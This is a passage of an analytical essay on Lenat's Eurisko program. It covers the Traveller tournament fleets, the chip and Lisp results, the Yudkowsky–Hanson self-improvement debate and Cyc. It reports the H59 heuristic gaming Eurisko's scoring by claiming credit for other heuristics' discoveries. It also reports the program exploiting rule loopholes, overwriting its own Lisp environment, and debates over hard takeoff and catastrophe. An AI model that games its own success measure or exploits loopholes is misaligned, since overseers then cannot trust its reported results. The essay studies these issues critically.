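Lenat's Stanford files contain *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982), a draft of possible rule changes dated 4 February 1982. Housman, who ran some of the tournament games, begins by noting that the winning ships of 1981 were the "Rocks" and the best weapon was the nuclear missile. He proposes limiting ammunition, allowing a small chance of hitting any ship however agile, and ending repairs. He also wants to stop players from buying single weapons just to absorb hits.

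Housman presents these as general problems with the game, not with one strange fleet. He complains of matches that had lasted more than 400 turns without a result, which cannot have been Eurisko's. He also writes that "designers" were buying weapons to absorb damage. Some players had evidently found a few of the same weaknesses on their own, although others may have copied the published fleet.

The draft also helps show how much time Lenat had. He told Johnson that the organisers announced the final rules only a week or so before the second tournament. He said that this would not have been long enough for Eurisko to find a winning design in the first year, but that the heuristics from 1981 made it enough in the second. If the date on the file is right, though, he had known for five months what sort of changes the organisers were considering, even if he may still have had only a week with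 the final version.

Most of Eurisko's old designs were now illegal or useless. Lenat writes that its general heuristics still worked, and that the rule about near-extremes quickly led to a ship with almost no defence. Most ships in the 1982 fleet were very fast and had no armour. They still had no large weapons, although the new rules had made those much cheaper. Experienced players jeered, as they had the year before. The ships with almost no defence were decisive in the final, where the opponent again resigned without firing.

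This second win is better evidence for the program than the first, because it suggests that Eurisko had learned something that still worked after the rules changed. But it is much harder to check. Lenat gives no ship-by-ship description of the fleet, and Hobby Pages looked for one and found none. Pete, a player on a Traveller forum who tried to collect all the sources, found that accounts disagreed even on whether special tournament rules applied.

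### How the story changed in the retelling

Lenat's 1983 paper describes two opposite fleets, one slow and heavily armoured, the other fast and unarmoured. About 25 years later, he described a single strategy to Gladwell, a fleet of small ships, like patrol boats, with "powerful weapons but absolutely no defense and no mobility". One hit would sink any of them, but there were so many that the losses did not matter.

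The records from the 1980s describe no such fleet. The 1981 ships were nearly immobile and the 1982 ships had no defence, but neither fleet relied on powerful weapons. *How David Beats Goliath*, a blog post on game design, repeats Gladwell's summary that Eurisko sent a thousand defenceless ships into battle, ten times the limit Lenat gives in his paper.

jonoff, a commenter in an online discussion, put Johnson's description next to Gladwell's and wondered whether Lenat had forgotten the strategy or Johnson had got it wrong. Johnson's version is the one to trust, since it agrees with both the 1983 paper and the list in the game's magazine. Players who have gone back to the sources, such as Spinward Flow on a Traveller forum, also describe slow armoured rocks in 1981 and fast unarmoured ships in 1982.

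The best-known story about the 1982 fleet is that it destroyed its own damaged ships. In Gladwell's version, the new rules rewarded a fleet's agility, which fell when a ship was damaged, so Eurisko had every damaged ship sink itself to raise it again. Lenat had already told a smaller version in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, where one loophole opened by the new rules involved a ship that fired on itself when damaged. He left the story out of his main paper on Eurisko, published the same year.

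Sceptics object that the game let ships fire only at the enemy. However, Housman's draft would have let players abandon a damaged ship, and a change proposed in a comment inserted in the draft would have calculated a fleet's agility only from the ships still in its lines. Under those two rules, a player could have legally restored the fleet's agility by giving up a crippled ship, without firing at it. Both rules were only proposals, and the organisers may not have adopted them.

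Lenat is also the source of the story that the organisers threatened to end the contest. He told it to Johnson in 1984, and Drexler repeated it in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, in a passage that Munn and colleagues quote. The story spread from the book to players, one of whom remembered reading it and thinking that this must be why the tournaments had stopped so soon.

Hobby Pages gives a milder version, in which the organisers only asked Lenat not to take part. Neither version includes a statement from the organisers. When Lenat finished his main paper in October 1982, he was still looking forward to the 1983 contest and described some of its new rules. If there was a threat, he either heard of it later or chose not to mention it. Some request to stay away seems likely, since he did stay away, but he is the only source for the threat.

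### Mathematics

Lenat gives the fullest figures for mathematics, the subject in which AM had run out of ideas. Eurisko started with about 200 concepts from set theory and number theory and ran for about 500 hours. It considered another thousand concepts and judged 200 of them interesting, and people who later inspected those 200 agreed. The 200 included 11 valuable new heuristics and 7 useful new kinds of slot.

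One of the heuristics was that if Eurisko was going to use an inverse function (one that undoes another function) even once, it should usually look for a fast way to compute it. Eurisko had learned this from experience, since multiplying numbers is quick but finding all the ways to factor a number is slow.

Three of the new slots give some idea of what the less interesting concepts were like. Many of the functions Eurisko invented were close to one that always gives the same answer, one that returns its input, or the function Eurisko had altered to make them. This happened so often that it was worth giving heuristics a separate slot for each case.

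Lenat was disappointed that Eurisko found no powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. He suggests that great mathematicians had left little for a shallow search to find, or that he had organised the mathematical knowledge too rigidly. The failure was serious because he had built Eurisko to supply the heuristics that AM lacked. He also reports no new mathematics, though he hopes some might turn up at the edges of number theory.

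### Three-dimensional chips

Eurisko did better at designing chips with several stacked layers of components. Lenat worked on this with James Gibbons, an electronics expert at Stanford. Eurisko generated a device, worked out its output for each input, and tried to describe the results in terms of functions it already had. It rated devices highly if they did a familiar job with less space, less power or fewer parts.

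At first the program worked with charges moving through pieces of semiconductor. It quickly reinvented the silicon diode and a standard kind of transistor. Lenat explains that these were "short sentences" in the language he had given it, much as prime numbers had been short definitions in Lisp. Gibbons thought this level of detail was too low, so they had the program work with the paths along which current could flow instead. Gibbons would then find a way to build anything interesting it produced.

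They began with systematic searches, partly to learn how large the space of designs was, and around this time a very compact memory element turned up by luck. They then went back to using heuristics. Almost at once, heuristics about symmetry produced a device that computes both OR and NAND (which is true unless both inputs are true) at the same time. The device needs only seven regions of material, or four each when many are stacked together and share regions.

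This device became the basic building block of the team's chip designs, so it is probably the most useful thing Eurisko found outside the game. The chip work took about ten times as much computer time as the fleets, with a hit rate of about one in 500. Lenat describes designs but does not report a working chip. Eurisko also found a new memory cell, but Johnson quotes Lenat as saying that the most efficient way to make it was on the surface of a Möbius strip, a loop with a half twist.

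### Edits to its own Lisp functions

Lisp programming was the field where Eurisko could most directly improve itself, and its best result there came from comparing two tests. EQ checks whether two things are the same object in the computer's memory, while EQUAL checks whether they have the same contents. Lenat had not specified how the tests were related, but Eurisko found from examples that any pair that passes EQ also passes EQUAL.

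A heuristic then suggested putting an EQ test at the start of EQUAL to make it faster. To Lenat's surprise, this worked. It should not have made much difference, but his version of Lisp had a small bug that made EQUAL slow when its two inputs were the same object. The program's users found the bug because of this change and fixed it immediately.

Eurisko next went through its own code, replacing EQUAL with EQ in some places and EQ with EQUAL in others. Switching to EQUAL, the looser test, was mostly useless, while switching to the stricter EQ mostly caused errors because the code sometimes needed to recognise two separate copies of the same list. Occasionally a change was an improvement. Johnson reports only that Eurisko was able to make parts of itself more efficient, which is true but more favourable than Lenat's account.

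The comparison of the two tests also led Eurisko to the concept of an atom, Lisp's name for a basic item that is not a list. It then began overwriting data attached to atoms and so "was able to destroy its environment", as Lenat puts it. It also discovered a way to join lists that is faster than the usual one but may damage the originals. From this it formed a class of fast but dangerous functions, a category that a Lisp programmer would find useful. Eurisko had learned sensibly from its mistakes, but this falls well short of a program that steadily improves itself. Lenat gives no figure for how much faster Eurisko became.

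### Evolution and Go

In another experiment, simulated animals competed and the fittest produced altered offspring. Eurisko looked for changes that tended to succeed together. If animals that were worse at fighting did well only when they were also better at sensing predators, Eurisko would be more likely to improve an animal's sensing whenever it made the animal a worse fighter. A single generation could then produce an animal with thicker fur, more fat, a whiter coat and smaller ears, all useful in the cold.

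Lenat writes that simulated evolution made almost no progress with random changes but went quickly when heuristics chose them. This kind of comparison, which is missing from the Traveller work, supports the idea that learned heuristics can make a search much more efficient. But he gives no measurements in the paper, and the animals lived in a world his team had programmed. He did not claim that real evolution works this way.

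The board game Go tested whether Eurisko's ideas about games were general. The person who wrote the strategies, such as feints and traps, took them from chess and bridge and did not know the rules of Go. Eurisko found versions that applied to Go, though Lenat admits that it never played very well.

### Loopholes in the rules

Lenat thought Eurisko had done best with the game and the chips because people had explored those two fields least. He concluded that a program like Eurisko should work on large, unfamiliar problems where it can test its ideas by simulation. He conceded that the argument was circular, because he had drawn the conclusion from the same successes he was using it to explain.

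Simulation also limits what a program can find. Lenat points out that a program experimenting in a simulated world that runs on Newton's laws may discover those laws but will never discover Einstein's. In Traveller, the simulated world was the rulebook. Lenat later told Gladwell that other players filled gaps in the rules with what they knew about real warfare, while Eurisko knew too little about the world to do that. So it found what the rules allowed, including a crew of 101 and guns meant to be hit. Little of this applied to real ships, and Lenat himself called the program's discoveries "synergistic loopholes rather than genuine naval insights".

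## The view that Eurisko showed what a good self-improving design could do

The writers who attached the most importance to Eurisko were less interested in the fleets than in how the program designed them. It had found loopholes in a wargame, which are of little use outside the game, but it had also rewritten some of the rules that guided its search. A program that gets better at searching might be useful, or dangerous, almost anywhere.

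### From Drexler's book to the hunt for the source code

Drexler, who in 1984 had expected systems like Eurisko to speed up engineering many times over, returned to the program in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He described its heuristics as evolving, with some generating new heuristics, others rating them, and the better ones surviving. He also described the self-crediting heuristic H59 and called such rules parasites. He concluded from the tournaments that an engineer and a program of this kind could each contribute to a design, and he expected such partnerships to change engineering.

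This case for Eurisko requires only that a program can propose designs that surprise its makers, and that the makers can recognise the good ones. It holds even if Eurisko didn't improve itself very much. Lenat and Gibbons had already worked in roughly this way on their chips. Drexler's 1984 article predicted that the great acceleration would come from Eurisko's successors.

Yudkowsky claimed more in his 1998 exchange with Hanson. When Hanson pointed out that Lenat now believed in collecting many small pieces of knowledge, Yudkowsky answered, "Lenat's wrong." He wrote that Cyc had failed all its major goals and was making little progress. He thought Lenat's career offered a comparison of the two approaches, since Lenat had won with one big insight and then failed with many smaller ones.

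The comparison between Eurisko and Cyc is weak because Eurisko had to win a game with written rules, while Cyc had to represent common sense, which has no written rules and no defined end. Lenat could have been right about what AI needed and still have failed to supply it in ten or fifteen years.

Yudkowsky envisioned a successor he called a seed AI, designed to understand and modify itself and to use each improvement to find more. He told Hanson that nature had no examples. Evolution, which is separate from the human mind, had improved human beings, whereas a seed AI would improve itself.

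By the end of 1999, Yudkowsky was calling Eurisko "the current record holder in seed AI", a title he said it had held "since 1982, God help us all". In *EURISKO article obtained*, Yudkowsky (1999) told a mailing list that he finally had a copy of *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat's old article on AM and Eurisko. He had been looking for it since he was about fourteen, and he hoped to learn whether the design contained any fundamental concepts that the secondhand accounts had missed.

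So when he told Hanson in 1998 that a big insight had produced a big win, he had not yet read even Lenat's introductory paper. The day after his announcement, he still didn't have the 1983 article, which contains most of the details. He could still have been right, and his one-sentence summary of Eurisko's core idea was accurate. But the secondhand accounts covered the tournaments much better than the bugs.

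Yudkowsky also wanted the program itself. He had written to Lenat at his company and received no reply. He knew where to find a printout, though, and in *Resend* he expected to get at least a paper copy if he still needed one after reading the articles. Another member of the list believed that a friend had got a copy from Lenat when they met years before, and said the friend had used it to build a program that roamed internet chat channels. Yudkowsky was very interested and asked for the friend's address. If the story is true, Lenat was less secretive than the legend suggests.

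Some people on these lists seem to have admired Eurisko a good deal. In a much later discussion that wodow started, a commenter called thom remembers members speaking of it "in reverent tones". He also remembers a young Yudkowsky warning that Lenat, when he first ran the program, should have seen some chance of a hard takeoff, a very rapid rise in an AI's abilities. This is one person's memory, but it fits what Yudkowsky wrote in 2009.

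### The argument in steps

Neither Drexler nor Yudkowsky set out a formal argument from Eurisko. Put together, their remarks suggest something like this:

1. Eurisko found winning designs that experienced players had missed, and it ran on a workstation of the early 1980s.
2. It did this partly because its heuristics worked on other heuristics.
3. What eventually stopped it was mainly faults in its design.
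4. A better design could remove those faults.
5. So a better-designed program could go much further, perhaps on similar hardware.

Nobody seriously disputes that the fleets won, but it is unclear how good the competition was. In the comments on *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, a 2009 post, one person argued that some Traveller players were extremely dedicated, even obsessive, and that a newcomer was very unlikely to beat them decisively two years in a row unless the program was contributing something. Another asked how many of these players had used a computer at all, or knew any relevant mathematics. The game's designers had used linear programming, but they had stopped at a fleet of twenty large ships. If nobody else was running thousands of simulated battles, a much simpler program than Eurisko might also have won.

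The commenter who defended Eurisko conceded that it might have been just a simulator, with Lenat judging the results. If so, the tournaments show the value of simulation, which was already known, and don't support the claim that heuristics working on heuristics contributed to the win. The best evidence for that claim is the heuristic about choosing values near an extreme, which by Lenat's account was still useful after the tournament rules changed. A simulator with no way of keeping general lessons would have had to start again.

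A sceptic in the same discussion accepted that Eurisko had learned something but denied that this was self-improvement. He called Traveller a simple formal puzzle whose rules were all in the program, so he considered winning it a success in machine learning. He thought the changes Eurisko had made to itself were trivial and that Lenat could easily have made them by hand. He would call it self-improvement only if a program had written a substantial amount of code that was useful for more than playing games.

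The sceptic's opponent answered that Eurisko had carried its lessons over to the new rules of 1982. The sceptic thought this didn't count, because the winning strategy had been much the same both times. If Lenat's 1983 paper is right, the two fleets were nearly opposites and the sceptic was wrong about that. He had a stronger case about the code, because Eurisko's successful edits to it were few and small.

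The best reason to think that Eurisko's design stopped it is that Lenat had already overcome two obstacles, AM's fixed heuristics and the junk that Eurisko produced at first, by changing the design. One might expect another redesign to remove the next obstacle.

But the next obstacle may have been a lack of knowledge. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry, which is friendly to Eurisko, says that its ability was "greatly limited" because someone had to enter many new concepts and starting heuristics for every field. A defender can reply that this was itself a design flaw, since a better program would have learned from books or experience.

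This reply is too general, because it could explain any failure. If a program ran out of memory, one could say that its design should have needed less. If every shortcoming counts as a design fault, then design faults did stop Eurisko, but knowing this doesn't help anyone decide whether to look for a new idea or buy a larger computer. The claim becomes interesting only when someone says which change to the program would have kept it going. Yudkowsky eventually said what he thought was missing, but not how to build it.

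Even if a designer removed the fault, the improved program would go further only if its gains led to enough further gains, and it is hard to know in advance whether they would. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* drew an objection about testing. Before a program replaces itself with a new version, it should check that the new version is better. The most important thing to check is how well the new version can write the next one, but the only way to test that is to have it write one, which then needs the same test, and so on forever.

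The answer in the thread was that the chain of tests can stop early. The old version can give the new one programming problems that are hard for the old version to solve but whose solutions it can check. A new version that does well on these will probably be good at improving itself. This seems right for problems where checking is quick. It would have helped Eurisko less, because judging a rule about designing ships took far longer than judging a ship.

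There was also no theory that could predict how large the gains would be. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report on AI takeoff, quotes a 2010 survey in which the researcher Anders Sandberg found "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". In an intelligence explosion, smarter systems build still smarter ones. People had long argued about this process informally, with Eurisko among the examples, but had seldom tried to quantify it.

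### Why Eurisko did not take off, according to Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky, who did most to keep Eurisko's reputation alive, also gave an explanation of why it stalled, as part of a longer argument with Hanson in late 2008 about whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts from that argument.

Hanson began by imagining a company that improves a set of tools, uses the better tools to improve the set again, and keeps everything to itself until it can take over most industries. He thought Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer, had come closest to doing this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help build better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing to a thousand astonished professionals. Then he lost most of his funding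 and the team dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones.

Yudkowsky thought the feedback in Engelbart's loop was too weak. He proposed a factor called recursivity, roughly how fast a competitor's output becomes part of its resources or changes how it is built. A better text editor helps a programmer type and organise, but it doesn't change the programmer's brain. Yudkowsky focused mostly on this factor, and thought it helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

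Eurisko doesn't fit this explanation well, as Yudkowsky knew, because it too stalled even though its output changed how it worked. The heuristics it wrote could then rewrite other heuristics, and in his 2008 post *Recursion Magic* he rated it as more recursive than either human beings or evolution.

His distinction between levels of optimisation helps to locate the problem. In another post of the debate, he separated the process that builds a thinker, the thinker's own machinery, and what the thinker knows. He put knowledge about how to think on its own level, above ordinary knowledge. The table gives human examples of his levels and applies the levels to Eurisko.

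| Level | In people | In Eurisko |
|---|---|---|
| What builds the thinker | evolution | Lenat |
| The machinery of thought | the circuits of the brain | the control loops and other Lisp code |
| Knowledge about how to think | the scientific method | heuristics about heuristics |
| Knowledge about the subject | how gravity works | small weapons beat a few giant guns |
| The problem at hand | building a bridge | designing a fleet |

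People have improved enormously at the three lower levels while their brains have stayed much the same. But Yudkowsky expected that if an AI took on the redesign of its own machinery as one more problem to solve, its results at the bottom level of the table would change the top level. The AI would then use the improved machinery to work on the same problem again.

Eurisko partly succeeded in improving itself. It changed its knowledge about how to think and assembled some new procedures for running heuristics, which is more than a person can do to a brain. But it never managed to improve its main control loop, and most of its code stayed as Lenat had written it.

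Yudkowsky himself attributed Eurisko's limits to the quality of its edits. Its changes to itself were either blind or produced by some simple rule, and both are slow ways to search a very large space of possible programs. Lenat helped by pruning the rules, until he too could not improve the program further. Yudkowsky thought Eurisko lacked insight, by which he meant abstract knowledge. Someone who has learned calculus, for instance, can solve many problems that they would otherwise have to attack one at a time.

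The failed edit to the heuristic H12 is a good small example. Eurisko had to try loosening only the first of H12's two tests to find out that this gained nothing, though a programmer who understood what the tests were for could have predicted the result without running anything.

Eurisko's lack of insight does not show that a researcher's insight will fix it, although Yudkowsky used the same word for both. A researcher's discovery might give a program this ability, but so might an enormous number of examples or many small pieces of engineering. If either of those alternatives worked, the 2008 explanation would be correct but the insight-driven view would be wrong.

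Yudkowsky described seed AI more cautiously than the Eurisko legend might suggest. He warned that a project couldn't rely on self-improvement to make an unintelligent program intelligent. The designers would first have to build a system with some general intelligence before its changes to itself would matter much.

He also described how weaker programs would run out of improvements. The simplest apply a fixed set of routines until those routines can find nothing more to improve. A program that works by search can sometimes find more if it has more computing power, but it needs exponentially more power to keep making steady gains. A more capable program can always find some small improvement, but only its programmers can open up new areas for improvement. Eurisko seems to belong somewhere among these. It occasionally opened up new areas by adding new kinds of slot, but Lenat still made the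 large changes.

If a program needs general intelligence before it can benefit much from improving itself, then Eurisko, which had none, should have been expected to stall. But Eurisko, including its tournament results, is then also weak evidence about what would happen to a program that had general intelligence. It still shows that rules can usefully rewrite rules, but not how much intelligence would be enough, which is what Hanson and Yudkowsky most needed to know.

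### A rule that raised its own score

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), a paper on how advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to behave, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro instead used Eurisko as an example of a system's measure of success no longer matching actual success. He pointed to H59, the heuristic that put its name on other heuristics' discoveries. He compared it with people who take drugs for the pleasure that normally comes from doing something worthwhile, and noted that companies have similar parasites.

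He argued that a sufficiently capable AI would try to protect its score from corruption. An AI that wants to win games, for example, has a reason to guard its score if it understands that a corrupted score would lead it to lose. Eurisko had no such understanding, so Lenat had to guard the score himself.

H59 matters to the hope that a better self-improving design would go further, because a program that can rewrite more of itself has more ways to find a better method but also more ways to make a useless one look good. Lenat could spot H59 because it was only a few lines long and he could watch what it did, but he might have missed the same trick in a program that had rewritten itself a thousand times.

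### The quarrel over rebuilding it

In 1999 Yudkowsky asked a mailing list where he could get a copy of Eurisko's source code, but by 2009 he no longer wanted other people to have it. When *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* proposed an open-source version for anyone to play with, he replied that he was glad Lenat had never published the original. He thought anyone who rebuilt it would not be doing "a service to the human species".

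His reason concerned what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI that people can rely on to be good for them. He argued that if an AI is going to rewrite itself many times, each change has to preserve its goals, and only a precise theory of how the AI thinks could guarantee that. Eurisko's approach was to throw together whatever worked. He wrote that this path, followed far enough, "leads to shattered planets". He added at once that he was only calling Eurisko a first step along that path, not saying it had gone far enough.

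The poster asked Yudkowsky whether he really thought AI was so easy that a cool program might suddenly turn into a catastrophe. Yudkowsky said that it depended how cool. He didn't know the space of self-modifying programs very well, so he gave a noticeable probability of disaster to anything even slightly more impressive than what people had already tried. If programmers kept making such programs a little more impressive, they would eventually cause a disaster, and he didn't know how many steps that would take.

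Several commenters found this hard to take seriously. One pointed to a 2005 paper by leading researchers, presented at one of the field's best conferences, in which a long and complicated learning algorithm controlled a simulated monkey in a playroom of five by five squares. He did not expect the monkey to break out and take over the world, "at least, not anytime soon". Another person replied that slow progress was no guarantee, because a small change in an AI might have a very large effect, just as humans can do vastly more than apes with very similar brains.

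Others disputed the idea that Eurisko was a special first step towards dangerous AI. One of them wrote that computers were also a first step and couldn't be undone, and that Eurisko, too, already existed. But he conceded that rebuilding it might be the next step, which people could still decide not to take.

Commenters also disagreed about whether trial and error was a bad way to learn. One mocked it as designing aircraft by adding feathers and wings until something flew. Another pointed out that people had built working aeroplanes before they had a good theory of flight. The analogy supports the experimenters up to a point, but early aviators risked mainly their own lives, and Yudkowsky's objection was that people might not get a second attempt with a self-improving AI.

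Another objection was that Yudkowsky was too credulous. One reader found it strange that he accepted all of Eurisko's reported achievements, and even thought the program dangerous, when nobody but Lenat had seen the code. The reader suspected that Eurisko was a "mechanical Turk", like the eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside. If so, Eurisko would be no evidence of what self-improvement can do, and rebuilding it would be harmless.

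A commenter called rwallace thought the warnings about Eurisko were the real danger. He believed that humanity could not survive forever on one planet with shrinking resources, and that it needed better software to help manage complicated problems. He imagined a young researcher who would have rebuilt Eurisko and learned something crucial from it, but who took a job making video games after hearing that it might destroy the world.

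His opponent broke this fear into six claims, made an offhand guess at the probability of each and multiplied them, which gave about one in 50,000. The guess that lowered the result most was a 1 percent chance that such warnings would disrupt progress in any important way. Breaking Yudkowsky's fear into six claims could also produce a small number, and neither calculation would be much evidence about Eurisko.

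Another criticism, a practical one, was that keeping a dangerous method secret might only ensure that careful researchers knew less about it than reckless ones. Yudkowsky also seems to have worried about the effect of speaking up. When somebody said that the warning had made them want to join the project even more, he replied that this was why he usually didn't discuss the dangerous paths until someone he could influence began to advocate one. He thought plenty of idiots would treat a warning as instructions.

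People can now run the code that Yudkowsky was glad to see unpublished, and none of the later comments under the post reports anything alarming. This hardly refutes him, because he had said in 2009 that Eurisko itself was not far enough along the path. It does count against the stronger warning that thom remembers, that Lenat should have feared a takeoff when he first switched the program on. Yudkowsky could still reply that a risk may be worth worrying about beforehand even if nothing comes of it. But he never said how large he thought the risk was, and without some figure it is hard to see what a harmless Eurisko could count against.

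## The view that Eurisko showed the need for more knowledge

Lenat himself came to think that Eurisko had needed more knowledge rather than a cleverer design. He made this case in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) with Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped to create expert systems, programs that solve problems in one field with rules collected from its specialists. They thought Eurisko's methods were probably good enough, and blamed the limits of AM and Eurisko on how little both programs knew at the start. They compared the two programs to a campfire that dies out because it is too small, and too far from the nearest trees, to start a bigger fire.

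Lenat at first blamed AM's decline on its heuristics, and Johnson reports that adding some new ones raised the hit rate slightly. Later he expected a shortage of computer time to finally stop Eurisko, though he hoped the limit would be the need to learn new representations. He decided instead that the program lacked "consensus reality", meaning the things that nearly everyone knows and nobody bothers to say, such as that water flows downhill.

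Beings, a still earlier program that Lenat wrote as a graduate student, had a similar problem. It consisted of about a hundred pieces of code that each simulated an expert, and the experts worked together to write a program. They wrote the one program he had planned for and could do nothing else. One of the experts was a psychologist, and Lenat told Johnson that of the 500,000 things a psychologist might know, he had put in only the ten that the job required. At the time he thought the mistake was having such a specific target, so he gave AM no target at all. His later explanation, that the programs needed more knowledge, fits Beings at least as well.

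### Why a program that knows little learns slowly

Lenat and Feigenbaum's argument starts from expert systems. One of these, Dendral, worked out the structure of molecules from chemical formulas and laboratory measurements, and it needed little search because it contained so much knowledge. For the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, geometry alone allowed 42,867,912 structures. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form cut this to 14,715,814, and rules for reading a mass spectrum cut it to 1,284,792. General chemical principles removed about 200,000 more. Rules for reading nuclear magnetic resonance measurements then left a single structure.

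Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that learning, like other difficult tasks, should depend on knowledge. A program with a lot of knowledge about a subject can often determine quickly whether to keep a new generalisation, but a program with little knowledge has to find out by slow trial. It therefore learns slowly, and its knowledge remains limited. Yudkowsky's complaint that Eurisko lacked insight is similar, but he meant abstract knowledge, whereas Lenat also wanted a great mass of particular facts.

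They also claimed that knowledge was the only important thing missing. In their view, researchers already understood deduction, induction and analogy well enough, and an intelligent program would not need a sophisticated new control structure. They made fun of the hope for a "Secret Ingredient" of intelligence, a few elegant laws like Maxwell's equations in physics. If they were right, the insight-driven view was wrong, despite Eurisko's success at Traveller.

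Lenat and Feigenbaum themselves raised the obvious objection that babies seem to start with nothing and still learn a great deal. They answered that evolution has given babies brains well suited to learning about the world, and senses that filter what reaches them. This is probably true, but it helps their opponents. What evolution gave babies sounds more like a good design than a million facts, and if babies need it, a program may need it too. Lenat and Feigenbaum said the question was beyond the scope of their paper.

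They also did not describe any run in which Eurisko kept making progress after being given a large stock of everyday facts, because no such stock existed. Their explanation therefore rested on Lenat's experience with the program and on an argument from other programs, such as Dendral, that is hard to extend to Eurisko. A chemist can use a rule for reading a spectrum to reject structures directly, but knowing that water flows downhill does not help a mathematician decide which definitions to reject. In Traveller, the rulebook contained everything that mattered. Lenat needed some reason to think that facts from one field would help in another.

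### Why analogy needs a large stock of facts

He found the reason in analogy. When two things share unexplained similarities, looking for more is worthwhile, because a common cause may have produced them all. People constantly reason this way when their specialist knowledge runs out. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagine an engineer with an unfamiliar circuit who thinks about leaks in water pipes, or remembers the last few times the car broke down.

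*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) shows how a program might use an analogy to generate new ideas. Suppose it has matched medicine with warfare, so that bacteria correspond to enemy soldiers, infection to invasion and drugs to weapons. It also has a military heuristic about sending infiltrators to undermine the enemy from within, but no medical counterpart. Since there may be one, the program can copy the heuristic, replace each military term with its medical counterpart, and propose the result as a new idea about treating disease.

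The program could not have had this idea if it knew only medicine. The best analogy for a new problem may come from almost any field, and nobody can predict which one. Lenat and Feigenbaum reasoned that if good analogies are spread evenly over everything people know, a program needs about 30 percent of that knowledge to have a 30 percent chance of containing the right one. They admitted that the spread might well be uneven.

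The number of possible comparisons also grows much faster than the number of facts. The 146 concepts that Lenat typed in for Traveller form about 21,000 pairs, counting each order separately, while a million concepts would form about a trillion. On this account, Eurisko's search for analogies to the energy gun found little because it had so few other concepts to compare the gun with.

Most of the trillion pairs are worthless, though. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd give the example of juries and doughnuts, which both come in twelves. To avoid such pairs, a program needs some knowledge of causes or another way to go straight to the promising ones. Lenat and Feigenbaum had no general method for this. They proposed to "finesse it for now", wait until a large program was finding analogies by long searches, and then ask what people know that lets them skip the search. So the problem that heuristics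 were meant to solve in AM and Eurisko remained, and adding more facts made it bigger.

### Cyc and the part planned for discovery

Cyc was Lenat's attempt to build this stock of knowledge. He and his colleagues rejected the easy option of loading an encyclopedia's text into a computer, because the AI programs of the time could get practically nothing out of raw text. Instead, people would have to rewrite the knowledge by hand as frames, which were records with slots like those of Eurisko's units.

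The team was more interested in what an encyclopedia's writers left out than in what they wrote. The first article they worked on was about coke, the fuel that remains when coal is heated without air. The article mentions that people use coke to extract metal from ore, but it doesn't explain why anyone would bother, since readers know that people run industrial processes to make things worth more than the ingredients. The team entered that knowledge as well. They were surprised by how much of the missing knowledge concerned economics and human motives. While working on two short sentences, which said that Napoleon died on St Helena and that Wellington was saddened, they wrote down why people spread news about famous people, and this led them to draw up a tree of human goals.

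Such facts were supposed to stop expert systems from making silly mistakes. A medical program might have the rule that a patient who says yes when a doctor asks about a symptom has that symptom. Specialists normally add exceptions to such a rule one at a time, after the program has made a mistake. Cyc could infer several of them from its facts about conversation and memory, such as that the patient may have misunderstood the question, misremembered, or lied.

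Lenat and colleagues planned to encode about 400 articles themselves, chosen to be as different as possible. Between 1988 and 1993, a team of 10 to 50 people would add the other 30,000 or so, each by copying the most similar existing entry and changing what was different. At one paragraph per person per day, that would take about 150 person-years.

The plan for Cyc included Eurisko's kind of discovery from the start. Lenat and his colleagues suggested leaving Cyc to run overnight, as Lenat had done with Eurisko, to look for interesting analogies and store them. By 1987 discovery had become the last of three stages. People would first enter knowledge by hand, at a roughly steady rate. Once the program knew enough to understand ordinary language, it would learn faster by reading and talking to people. When it reached the limits of what humanity knows, it would have to do its own research. Lenat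 and Feigenbaum expected the first two stages to take about a decade each.

They drew a graph on which the rate of learning by discovery rises with the amount a program already knows. They placed AM, Eurisko and every other program yet written so far to the left that the curve was almost flat. Cyc was meant to give a program enough knowledge to reach the point where the curve began to climb. So Lenat had not given up on a program that makes discoveries and gets faster at making them, and he called the hand-built knowledge base a "seed".

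Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that people know about a million things, and three rough calculations gave results near that figure. In one, they multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each. In another, they assumed that people store four lasting memories an hour from birth to adulthood, which makes 800,000 over 200,000 hours. They thought that a seed with 20 to 50 percent of the total might be enough.

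### Hanson's case for Cyc and Yudkowsky's reply

In *Recursion Magic*, Yudkowsky praised Eurisko but said that Lenat had gone on to waste his life on Cyc. Hanson defended Lenat in *I Heart Cyc*, a post of December 2008, arguing that anyone who admired Eurisko so much should take seriously what Lenat had learned from it. He took the lesson to be that "architecture is overrated" and that AI programs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, a problem researchers had made worse by starting every project from scratch.

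Cyc seemed to Hanson to hold only a small fraction of common sense, and he saw little in it to suggest that human-level AI was coming soon. He listed complaints that others had made, such as its logic-like language, its reliance on encyclopedia articles and its secrecy. But he thought a project had to start somewhere, and no other source came near Cyc's size and range. If knowledge mattered as much as Lenat believed, serious AI projects would want to import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own formats, so Cyc could hardly have been a waste.

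Hanson went on to argue that if architecture is overrated, a team with a better architecture is less likely to leap ahead suddenly. A small group might think of a new design and keep it to itself. It would have much more trouble collecting a million facts alone, and if it bought or copied them, its rivals could do the same. In a 2010 post he compared minds to cities. A city works well when people have got a great many details right, so nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to let one town suddenly overtake all the others.

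Lenat's own graph poses a problem for this argument. If learning speeds up once a program knows enough, the first team to reach that point could pull away from everyone else, even though content got it there. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends not only on content mattering but also on it spreading among competitors before any of them reaches the steep part of the curve, and Cyc itself was mostly private.

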